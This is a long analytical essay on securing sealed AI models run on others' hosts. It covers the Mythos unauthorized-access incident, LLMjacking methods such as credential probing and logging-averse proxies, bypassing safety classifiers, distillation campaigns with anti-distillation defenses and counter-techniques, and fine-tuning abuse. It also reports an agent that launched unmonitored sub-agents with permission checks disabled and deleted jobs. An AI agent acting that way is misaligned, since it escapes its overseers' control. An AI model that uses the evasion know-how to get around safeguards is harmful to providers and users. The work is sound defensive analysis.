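Both incidents suggest the same safeguards for a sealed model: authorization for each request, a display that the host cannot alter, and logs that the host cannot edit. An operator might reply that approving each request is practical for a billion-dollar transfer, or for loading or changing a model, but not for ordinary use. If a careful check takes three minutes and a busy service receives a million prompts a day, approving every prompt would take 50,000 hours of work daily, or 6,250 people on eight-hour shifts. Requiring three approvers per prompt would take almost 19,000 people. DigiNotar had limited manual approval to unusual certificates, and its software signed routine ones automatically. An unusual certificate required an operator with a smartcard, a second person to let the operator into the secure room, and a verification before the certificate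 was created, but the intruder never had to enter the room.

Human approval is practical for loading a model, because loading is rare and the check is simple. Each approver uses a device separate from the host to compare a digest of the weights file with the one the vendor has published. Changes to a model are also rare enough for people to approve, and they merit the effort because their effects persist, as with Bybit's wallet. But approvers would struggle to know what a change does. A common way to change a model is to add an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained separately. A digest identifies the adapter but doesn't show what it does, and neither would reading its numbers. To understand what they are approving, approvers also need to see the results of tests that someone else ran on exactly that file.

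Reserving the safeguards for rare acts leaves prompts unprotected by them, as DigiNotar's routine certificates were. Even if three people carefully approve the loading of a model, each on a separate screen, an intruder on the host can start sending prompts a minute later. Strict approval of changes would prevent the intruder from retraining the model, but not from using or distilling it.

Some control over prompts is still possible without human approval. The display is the only safeguard that requires a person to look at it. Software can check the authorization of every prompt in a fraction of a second if, for instance, each doctor's device signs its prompts with a key that the host does not have. An intruder would then have to compromise those devices as well as the host, and could use the model only through the compromised devices.

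Logging and log checks can also be automated. The test that exposed DigiNotar's rogue certificates looked only for certificates without a matching record, so nobody had to read them one by one. A hospital could compare the number of prompts the enclave records answering with the number its doctors' devices record sending. If the enclave's count were ten thousand higher, that would be a clear warning, and finding it wouldn't require reading any patient's details. The comparison detects misuse only after the answers have gone out, so its value depends on how often it runs. DigiNotar noticed the misuse nine days after the first rogue certificate was issued. At the 1,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, an intruder could collect about 780 million tokens in nine days, but only 3.6 million between hourly checks.

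## Claude Mythos and hijacked cloud accounts: what running a model without permission yields

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company held it back from general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day. Nobody has reported that they took the weights, but they could send the model prompts and read its answers, which is all most users need.

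### Two weeks with a restricted model

Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions around 40 other organizations with access. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It had also written working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

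The unauthorized group met in a Discord channel devoted to information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). To find the model, they guessed its web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, with help from details that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI.

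The contractor's credentials evidently worked for more than the models the contractor was supposed to evaluate. If they had been limited to those models, a correct guess would have been useless. Adobe's signing service had a similar weakness in 2012. It recognized the build server but did not check what the server submitted for signing.

The group used Mythos regularly but avoided security work. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they gave it simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. This part of the story comes from one anonymous source. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had access but can't show what else they did with it.

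At first Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. The company published more details in a risk report in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes what Anthropic found after an outside tip in April. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and found that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

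The two accounts probably describe one incident. Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, exactly two weeks after the announcement, and both accounts place the access in a vendor's systems. But they differ on the method, since Bloomberg's source described one contractor's credentials and a guessed address. The Next Web also does not connect the two accounts.

If this was one incident, Anthropic learned of the access after two weeks, because somebody told it, and then took an hour and a half to end it. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, also quotes him as saying that China must already have got in. That was a guess, but a more careful group would not have given a reporter a demonstration.

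### The trade in stolen accounts

Other intruders steal access to models so they can sell it. The cloud security company Sysdig described the practice in 2024 and called it LLMjacking. The thieves in its report broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and copied the owner's cloud credentials. They had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services.

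The thieves tested credentials on Amazon's service by asking a Claude model for an answer with a maximum length of minus one token. This request always fails, but an error about the number means the credentials work and the model is switched on, while an "access denied" error means the credentials don't work. The thieves also checked whether the account owner had turned on logging of prompts, which Amazon's standard activity log does not record.

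Sysdig also found traces of a reverse proxy, a program that accepts prompts from many people and forwards each one using a credential from a pool. A seller can therefore let customers use a stolen key without seeing it, much as an HSM lets its owner use a key without reading it. The proxy's developers say it refuses any Amazon key that has prompt logging enabled, citing "privacy".

Sysdig's report became known for its estimate that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. The calculation started from Amazon's initial limit for Claude 2, which was 500,000 tokens a minute. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, so Sysdig used the average, $0.016. At the limit, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Sysdig then assumed that the thieves would do the same in four of Amazon's regions at once:

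500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This is a worst-case estimate, not a measured loss. It assumes that the thieves use every token of the allowance and that nobody checks the bill. It is also the cost to the victim. A thief who resells the access presumably earns much less, because few people would pay full price for an account that might stop working at any time.

The best-documented resellers are a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says that members collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. Some members wrote tools for abusing the services, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and buyers used them to make content, much of it sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network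 altered the services' capabilities to get past the safeguards and supplied detailed instructions for generating such images.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. With a court order, it seized a website the network depended on, and members began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have been a rival with reasons to exaggerate. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The seizure disrupted the business because the network could sell only access to models it didn't hold. If its members had held the weights, they could have sold the same product through another website.

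The evidence from 2026 includes fewer numbers, but it comes from a company that can see the traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the same risk report, highlights a passage about hijacked customer accounts and API keys. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use them against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. It caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time, because no single request looked harmful. The harm to an account's owner can therefore go far beyond the bill, since the model may already have permission to read the owner's files or run commands.

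The risk report also makes an economic argument about another route, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. If attackers could reliably hijack other people's agents this way, someone would already be using them for free computing. No large operation of that kind has come to light, so the practical barriers are probably high. This evidence is reasonable but not very strong, because thieves who can pick up exposed keys from public websites have little reason to try anything harder.

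These intruders all held credentials, and none is known to have controlled a host. Their cases show that unauthorized use of a model is worth money and can go on for weeks, but they are only indirect evidence of what a compromised host would yield.

### What control of a host could add

A hijacked account has its own usage limit, and the provider can lower that limit or close the account. A host processes every user's requests, so an intruder who controls it can use whatever capacity legitimate users leave idle, and can take more by delaying or dropping their prompts.

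The intruder may also avoid the checks that providers attach to accounts. A provider can verify a customer's identity, notice unusual payments, or review an account's requests over several weeks. Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models for such reviews. But an intruder at the host can insert prompts that don't belong to any account, and if the model is sealed, only the hospital could look for them.

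The models an intruder can reach depend on whose host it is. The hospital's machine runs only what the hospital has licensed, while a developer's own machines may run models that nobody outside the company has used. Anthropic's risk report disclosed one such model, Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's source claimed that the Discord group could use other unreleased models too. The risk report supports this only in part, because it mentions several models outside the contractors' assignments but doesn't say that all of them were unreleased.

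Filters are perhaps the biggest difference. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 to approved users, but the two have identical weights, as ai.rud.is points out. They differ in their classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Fable 5's safeguards can block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. If a vendor sealed Fable 5's weights but ran the classifiers on the host, an intruder on that host could bypass them by sending prompts straight to the sealed model, and would then have something close to Mythos 5.

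A failure at Anthropic shows how easily a model can end up running without its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people outside the company rate its models' answers. The Next Web attributes this to a single setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges in that time. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview also used it without those classifiers. Nobody had attacked the setting, but an intruder with administrative rights on a host could look for one like it.

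Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards because it still had the transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search them for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. After setting aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate safety tests, staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. An intruder who controls the host might leave no transcripts to search.

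The vendor can close much of this gap by running the classifiers inside the enclave with the model. Attestation then covers the classifiers, and the host can't reach the model without going through them. The classifiers would use some of the protected hardware's capacity, and updating them would require changing the attested program. The model also has refusals trained into its weights, which an intruder can't switch off from the host. But Storm-2139 built tools that got its customers past the safeguards on AI services, apparently without controlling a host, so trained refusals alone may not stop a patient intruder.

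### What only the weights give

Someone who uses a model through another party's machine can lose it when that party cuts off access, while someone who has stolen the weights keeps it. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers to comply with a government directive. It could do this because it controlled every copy in use. If a foreign intelligence service had held a copy of the weights, that copy would have kept running.

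The thief can also run as many copies as there are machines for, while an intruder on a host has to share the machines already there. The thief's prompts don't pass through anyone else's system, so they don't slow any doctors down and appear only in the thief's own logs.

This last advantage is smaller if nobody is monitoring the host. In an incident from the risk report, retold on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of them. Staff discovered them only because one deleted many other jobs. An intruder who only queried a model would not give that kind of warning.

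Someone stealing a model's weights has to get a very large file out unnoticed and then find expensive hardware to run it on, whereas the Discord group needed only a login and a web browser. Most criminals could not steal a leading model's weights anyway, because developers now guard specifically against criminals. Anthropic designed its weight protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but it says that neither it nor any other leading developer can reliably stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Ordinary criminals can therefore realistically aim only to use a model, while a state might also try to steal its weights.

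Anthropic expects that as developers check customers more strictly and make answers less useful for training a copy, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison. A vendor that strictly controls who may prompt a sealed model should therefore expect more attempts to break the seal. Vendors still have reason to control use, but the two protections have to be judged together.

### How much one server produces

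An intruder's total output is a simple product:

output = share of capacity × tokens per second × dwell time

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that its service generated about 14,800 output tokens a second on each server with eight graphics chips. An intruder who captured all of one such server would collect about 1.28 billion tokens a day, nearly 15 times as many as at the 1,000 tokens a second assumed earlier.

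The figure of 1.28 billion tokens a day is an average for servers that only generated answers, working in groups while other servers processed the prompts. A single server doing both jobs would produce less, as would one running a larger model than DeepSeek's. Current chips are faster than the H800s in these servers, which are a 2023 design. The figure is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for a modern server running a leading model.

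A server reaches such speeds only by working on many conversations at once. If one conversation receives 50 tokens a second, the intruder needs about 300 of them in parallel to use the server's full capacity. A program can easily run that many, but the activity is hard to hide from anyone who looks at the load. At night, though, a hospital's doctors ask few questions, and an intruder could use the whole server for eight hours without delaying anyone.

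The table applies the formula to four intruders, with output priced at $50 per million tokens, which Forrester gives as the list price for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two-week periods match how long the contractors had access to Mythos Preview.

| Share of the server | Dwell time | Output tokens | Value at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | One day | 1.28 billion | $64,000 |
| All of it, eight hours a night | Two weeks | 5.97 billion | $298,000 |
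| 1 percent | Two weeks | 179 million | $9,000 |
| One conversation (0.3 percent) | Eight hours | 1.44 million | $72 |

The dollar amounts are what a legitimate customer would have paid for the output, not what a thief could sell it for. They also leave out input, which takes capacity to process and may far exceed the output when an agent searches a large program for flaws.

In Sysdig's worst case, a stolen account uses 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, or 2.88 billion tokens a day. Sysdig's average price implies that half of these are output tokens. That is 1.44 billion a day, slightly more than the captured server produces, so a stolen account with a large enough quota can match a whole compromised server in volume. An intruder on the host, however, is limited only by the machine's capacity, unless something outside the host enforces a quota.

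An intruder who wants to resell access, or to train a copy on the model's answers, needs a lot of tokens, so removing them after one day instead of two weeks prevents most of the loss. The intruder in the table's last row finishes overnight, before a one-day response would remove them.

### When one answer is enough

The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and had complete, working exploits by morning. One overnight conversation at 50 tokens a second uses about 0.1 percent of the tokens the server can generate in a day. Even a hundred such conversations at once would use only about 11 percent.

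An exploit keeps working after the intruder loses access to the model, until the software's maker learns of the flaw and users install the fix. That may take a long time. One flaw that Anthropic found with Mythos, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Accounts differ on how quickly the model finds such flaws. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports on a test that Anthropic ran with American intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. An unnamed official interviewed by Finley said more cautiously that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The official's version is safer to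 rely on. An intruder who received only a list of vulnerabilities would still have to exploit them, though possibly without using the hijacked model.

The intruder's gain also depends on which other models are available. More than 100 security experts wrote to the US government in June 2026 that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. They were arguing against restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger, but many of them also said they regularly used other models for the same work. If a freely available model can find a given flaw, hijacking a restricted one does little more than save the intruder time. The gain is greatest in the months when the restricted model is clearly ahead of the others, which is also when its owner most wants to keep people out.

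Defenders also shorten the period. Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which are of little use to an intruder once users have updated. An intruder with the same model competes with the people allowed to use it, but has the easier task because one flaw they missed is enough.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026, argues that single exploits are less of a risk than attackers using AI at every stage of an operation, which lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer people. Apart from one case of distillation, the attackers it describes used Anthropic's less capable models, not Fable or Mythos. An attacker who works this way needs the model day after day, so losing access is a serious setback.

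An owner can therefore do much more to prevent some uses than others. Finding the intruder within a day would disrupt a reselling business or a long campaign, but it would be too late to stop an exploit written in one conversation on the first night. A token cap low enough to prevent that conversation would also leave the hospital's doctors almost unable to use the model.

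## The 2026 Claude distillation campaigns: copying a model from its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and of training their own models on the answers. It did not accuse them of taking Claude's weights. An intruder on a sealed model's host could collect answers the same way, by sending prompts and saving the replies.

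### How one model learns from another's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer goes through three steps:

1. Choose prompts that call for the ability the student should gain, such as fixing faults in a program.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, usually discarding the poor ones.
3. Train the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.

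Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the student predicted. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, use the standard loss for training on text alone:

text loss = −Σ log p(the teacher's token)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. The sum covers every token in the answer. A student that gave each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

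A developer who also has the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token can use a fuller version:

full loss = −Σ Σ q(token) × log p(token)

Here q is the teacher's probability, and the inner sum covers the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher has written "Take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1. The student gives the same words 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the teacher then writes "food", the text loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, however the student divides the other 0.5 between "water" and "milk". The full loss is 1.20, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Part of that gap comes from the student ranking "milk" above "water".

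A student trained only on text would eventually learn the same probabilities, because over many answers the teacher writes each word about as often as its probability implies. But estimating the 0.3 to within about 0.05 would take some 84 answers that all reached the same point. The student also learns from similar sentences, so seeing the probabilities reduces the number of answers it needs by less than this suggests, but it still learns more from each token when it also sees the probabilities of the alternatives.

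Logits contain the same information in another form. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual way to convert them to probabilities, which is to exponentiate each logit and divide by the sum of the exponentials. Distillers who work through a public interface generally don't have access to logits, according to *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of defenses against distillation.

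Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a student model trained on that reasoning learns how to break a problem down as well as the answer. The attack study *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) likewise found distillation substantially more effective with the reasoning than with the answers alone. Several providers therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

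### The accusations of February

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that open accounts in bulk and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests.

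MiniMax wanted to copy Claude's skill at writing software and using tools over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot sent prompts on coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

DeepSeek's smaller campaign used Claude to solve reasoning tasks, rewrite politically sensitive replies to get past censors, and grade answers against a list of criteria. A student model can learn from such grades by trial and error, so it can gain ability from a teacher without copying the teacher's text.

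Anthropic attributed the campaigns mainly through information about the requests, such as IP addresses and payment details. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers at the lab. Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. Few people outside Anthropic can check any of this, though Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

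Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, quotes no reply from the three companies but reports public scepticism. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused over how it collected data. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic may be hypocritical to complain, but that doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

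After a White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mostly in China, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

The campaigns grew after Anthropic exposed them. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

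By September the count for Alibaba had passed 151 million exchanges, all from May to July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

Some developers also collected prompts written by other people. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Sales of such recordings help fund the resellers, which Uren reports offer access at 70 to 90 percent below the official price.

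Volumes like these can be compared with what an intruder could produce on one captured server, at the 1.28 billion output tokens a day estimated earlier. If an exchange has 2,000 output tokens, the campaigns would have taken the following time:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Time on one captured server |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 5.3 days |
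| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | 20 days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 15 hours |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 236 days |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 36 days |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 5.3 days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 19 days |

The estimates of 2,000 tokens per exchange and of the server's speed may both be too high. A grade or a single step in a coding task may need only a few hundred tokens, which would shorten the times. But a server that also had to read the prompts, or ran a larger model, would take longer. If exchanges averaged 500 tokens and the server ran at half the speed, MiniMax's 20 days would become 10.

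An intruder could still match the earlier campaigns with a single server. Using the whole server for eight hours a night, the intruder would collect nearly 6 billion tokens in two weeks, most of what Moonshot had collected by February. Using only 1 percent of the server over the same two weeks would yield more than half of what DeepSeek had collected by February. A single host couldn't match Alibaba's campaign, whose busiest day would have needed almost five such servers at full capacity.

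### How much ability reaches the student

Training on a small number of well-chosen answers from another model can improve a capable model a lot. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a downloadable Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The trained model solved 15 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from 8. On graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge, its score rose less, from 49 percent to about 57.

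The team had selected those 1,000 questions from 59,000 that Gemini had answered, so a distiller using the same method would need 59,000 answers. Even if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens, the captured server could generate them all in about 11 hours.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compared distillation with learning by trial and error. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6 percent on the same competition, close to R1's own 79.8 percent. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47 percent. Competition problems have answers that a program can check, and neither experiment shows how well a student model would learn the long software tasks that MiniMax and Alibaba targeted.

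Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved performance in coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject. This would matter a lot for a sealed medical model, since an intruder might learn more from it than one would expect from the prompts. But the company gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

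Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to curb China's progress. Anthropic has since named SenseTime among the distillers, so he isn't a neutral source, and the numbers are a better reason for doubt than his claims.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's February total would equal 0.002 percent of that, and MiniMax's less than 0.2 percent. Most of the student models' knowledge must therefore have come from other sources. The *s1* student probably gained so much from 1,000 examples because its earlier training had already covered the mathematics, and it needed only to learn to work through problems at length.

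Counting exchanges also overstates how much new material the companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and some of Alibaba's engineers used Claude to help build their own systems. Copied answers can't replace computer chips either. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek released V4 late because it had tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's processors, and that it had to go back to NVIDIA's.

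But a token's share of the training data is a poor measure of its influence. Developers use relatively few tokens in the last stages of training, but those stages do much to determine how a model reasons and acts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 150 times the number of examples in *s1*, and MiniMax's 13 million were 16 times the number used to train R1's students. The companies also kept replacing thousands of banned accounts, which they probably wouldn't have done if the data made no difference.

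In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI go much further, naming six companies and calling distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which can't show what the models would have been like without distillation. Some of their dates are also wrong. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 by mid-2025, but neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was out by then, and R1 had appeared at the start of the year.

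EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Measuring it would require training the same student model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that distillation can give an already strong student particular abilities sooner and more cheaply.

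### What an intruder on the host could add

An intruder on a host can get everything that leaves the enclave, which may be more than a public service shows its customers. If the enclave sends out the full reasoning and a program on the host shortens it for the doctors, the intruder can save the full version. If the enclave returns logits, perhaps because hospital software uses them to estimate confidence, the intruder can train a student with the full loss. Many public providers have restricted access to logits, partly because they can also help an attacker recover some of the model's parameters. A vendor can avoid exposing the full reasoning or the logits by having the enclave shorten the reasoning itself and return only text.

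The intruder would also escape the checks that exposed the campaigns. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, looks harmless on its own. Anthropic recognizes a campaign when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An intruder on the hospital's host has no accounts to link, and the vendor can't see the prompts. The hospital might still notice if its medical model began answering thousands of questions about software.

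If the host handles prompts and answers unencrypted, as in the simpler arrangement described earlier, an intruder can copy the doctors' exchanges without sending any prompts, much as resellers record their customers' conversations. This adds nothing to the load, and comparing prompts sent with prompts answered would show no discrepancy. A cap on requests would limit the copying only if it also limited the doctors' use. The intruder would get only as many exchanges as the doctors produced, and most would be about medicine. End-to-end encryption between the doctors' devices and the enclave would prevent this copying.

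The student needs a base model that has already learned language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens, because the answers supply only a tiny fraction of that. Anyone can download a base model, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, so a small group can distil without training one from scratch. But the student starts with only the downloaded model's abilities, and the largest models take expensive hardware to train further. For a given student, the computing needed for one pass over the data is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so one pass over MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would take about a five-hundredth of the computing of a first training on 14.8 trillion. A company with its own models and chips can easily do that, but a criminal who has captured one hospital server may have nowhere to train the student, since the enclave won't run a training program for them.

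### Making answers less useful for training

Hiding the reasoning is the simplest defense. Anthropic and OpenAI both replace it with summaries, which leaves the final answer unchanged. But *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out that users lose a substantial amount of information this way. And when Allouah and colleagues trained student models on summaries from commercial models, even students that used no special technique still gained some ability. Anthropic also found that several Chinese developers had recovered hidden reasoning through ordinary requests, and it has since changed its service to make this harder.

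Other defenses alter the teacher's output. Antidistillation sampling, the best-known one, uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse, then makes the teacher more likely to choose them. Libon and colleagues tested it on 5,231 school mathematics problems, with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion. At settings that kept the teacher reasonably useful, the defense lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent, so legitimate users would also get more wrong answers.

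A distiller can undo part of the damage with little extra work. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and Libon and colleagues significantly raised the student's accuracy by deleting those passages before training. Allouah and colleagues had the student give more weight to the answers that helped it most. One of the less helpful answers began with a sensible remark about a spaceship's speed and then kept repeating the word "raiding". Against the leading defenses, students trained with this weighting were roughly 50 percent more accurate than the usual tests had suggested.

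The defenses also slow the teacher down. On the school problems, generation took 2.9 times as long as normal with the strongest defense that Allouah and colleagues tested, and 1.6 times as long with their own faster method. On a busy hospital server, even the faster method would cut capacity by more than a third.

Several newer methods let the teacher reason normally and then rewrite the reasoning. The rewriting seems to be essential. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) shows that telling a teacher to produce unhelpful reasoning from the start hardly worked, since students came within 3 percent of their normal accuracy. But Allouah and colleagues found that one rewriting defense could significantly lower the quality of the reasoning that users see. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes a gentler editing method because earlier defenses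 that hindered students more also tended to produce less accurate answers and less natural language. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that a defended model's reasoning can deteriorate while its final answers stay correct, so a test that checks only the answers would miss the harm.

A provider can limit this harm by altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend. It can also refuse to answer. Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards interfered, and switched to models it judged less protected. Refusals work for subjects that few customers need, but they wouldn't protect a medical model's skill at medicine.

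For a sealed model, any such defense would have to run inside the enclave, like the classifiers discussed earlier. But the enclave has no account or payment records to help identify suspicious prompts, so it would have to alter the answers for every user. A doctor who reads the model's reasoning to check a diagnosis could not safely use a version that the vendor had deliberately degraded.

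## Fine-tuning services: changing a model whose weights stay hidden

Unlike distillation, further training lets an intruder change the sealed model itself, which the hospital's doctors go on using. The intruder doesn't need to see the weights to do this. Cloud companies already sell fine-tuning to customers who upload examples and get back a model that behaves differently.

### What the customer sends and gets back

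Microsoft's cloud service Foundry fine-tunes several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a text file with one sample conversation per line, including the answer the model should give. Microsoft's samples teach a chatbot to answer general-knowledge questions correctly but sarcastically. The service accepts as few as 10 examples, but Microsoft says so few have no noticeable effect and recommends hundreds or thousands. Training takes minutes to hours.

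The customer gets back some measurements of how the training went and the new model's name, which combines the original model's name with a job number. Anyone with access can then use that name to send prompts to the model. The altered model stays in the cloud of Microsoft, which reserves it for the customer who trained it, encrypts it when it isn't deployed, and lets the customer delete it.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the newest models available, describes two automatic checks. Before training, software scans the examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rejects the job if it finds anything too severe. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the limits, and Microsoft logs only whether the model passed.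 OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories that OpenAI tests for on its own service, including propaganda and advice on illegal acts. Neither company's categories cover ordinary accuracy, so a model that learned to recommend slightly wrong drug doses might well pass.

Microsoft also lets ordinary users train a model but requires a higher role to deploy it. Someone with that role can turn on automatic deployment, which removes the pause between training and deployment. An intruder who takes over such an account can train and deploy a model without anyone else's help.

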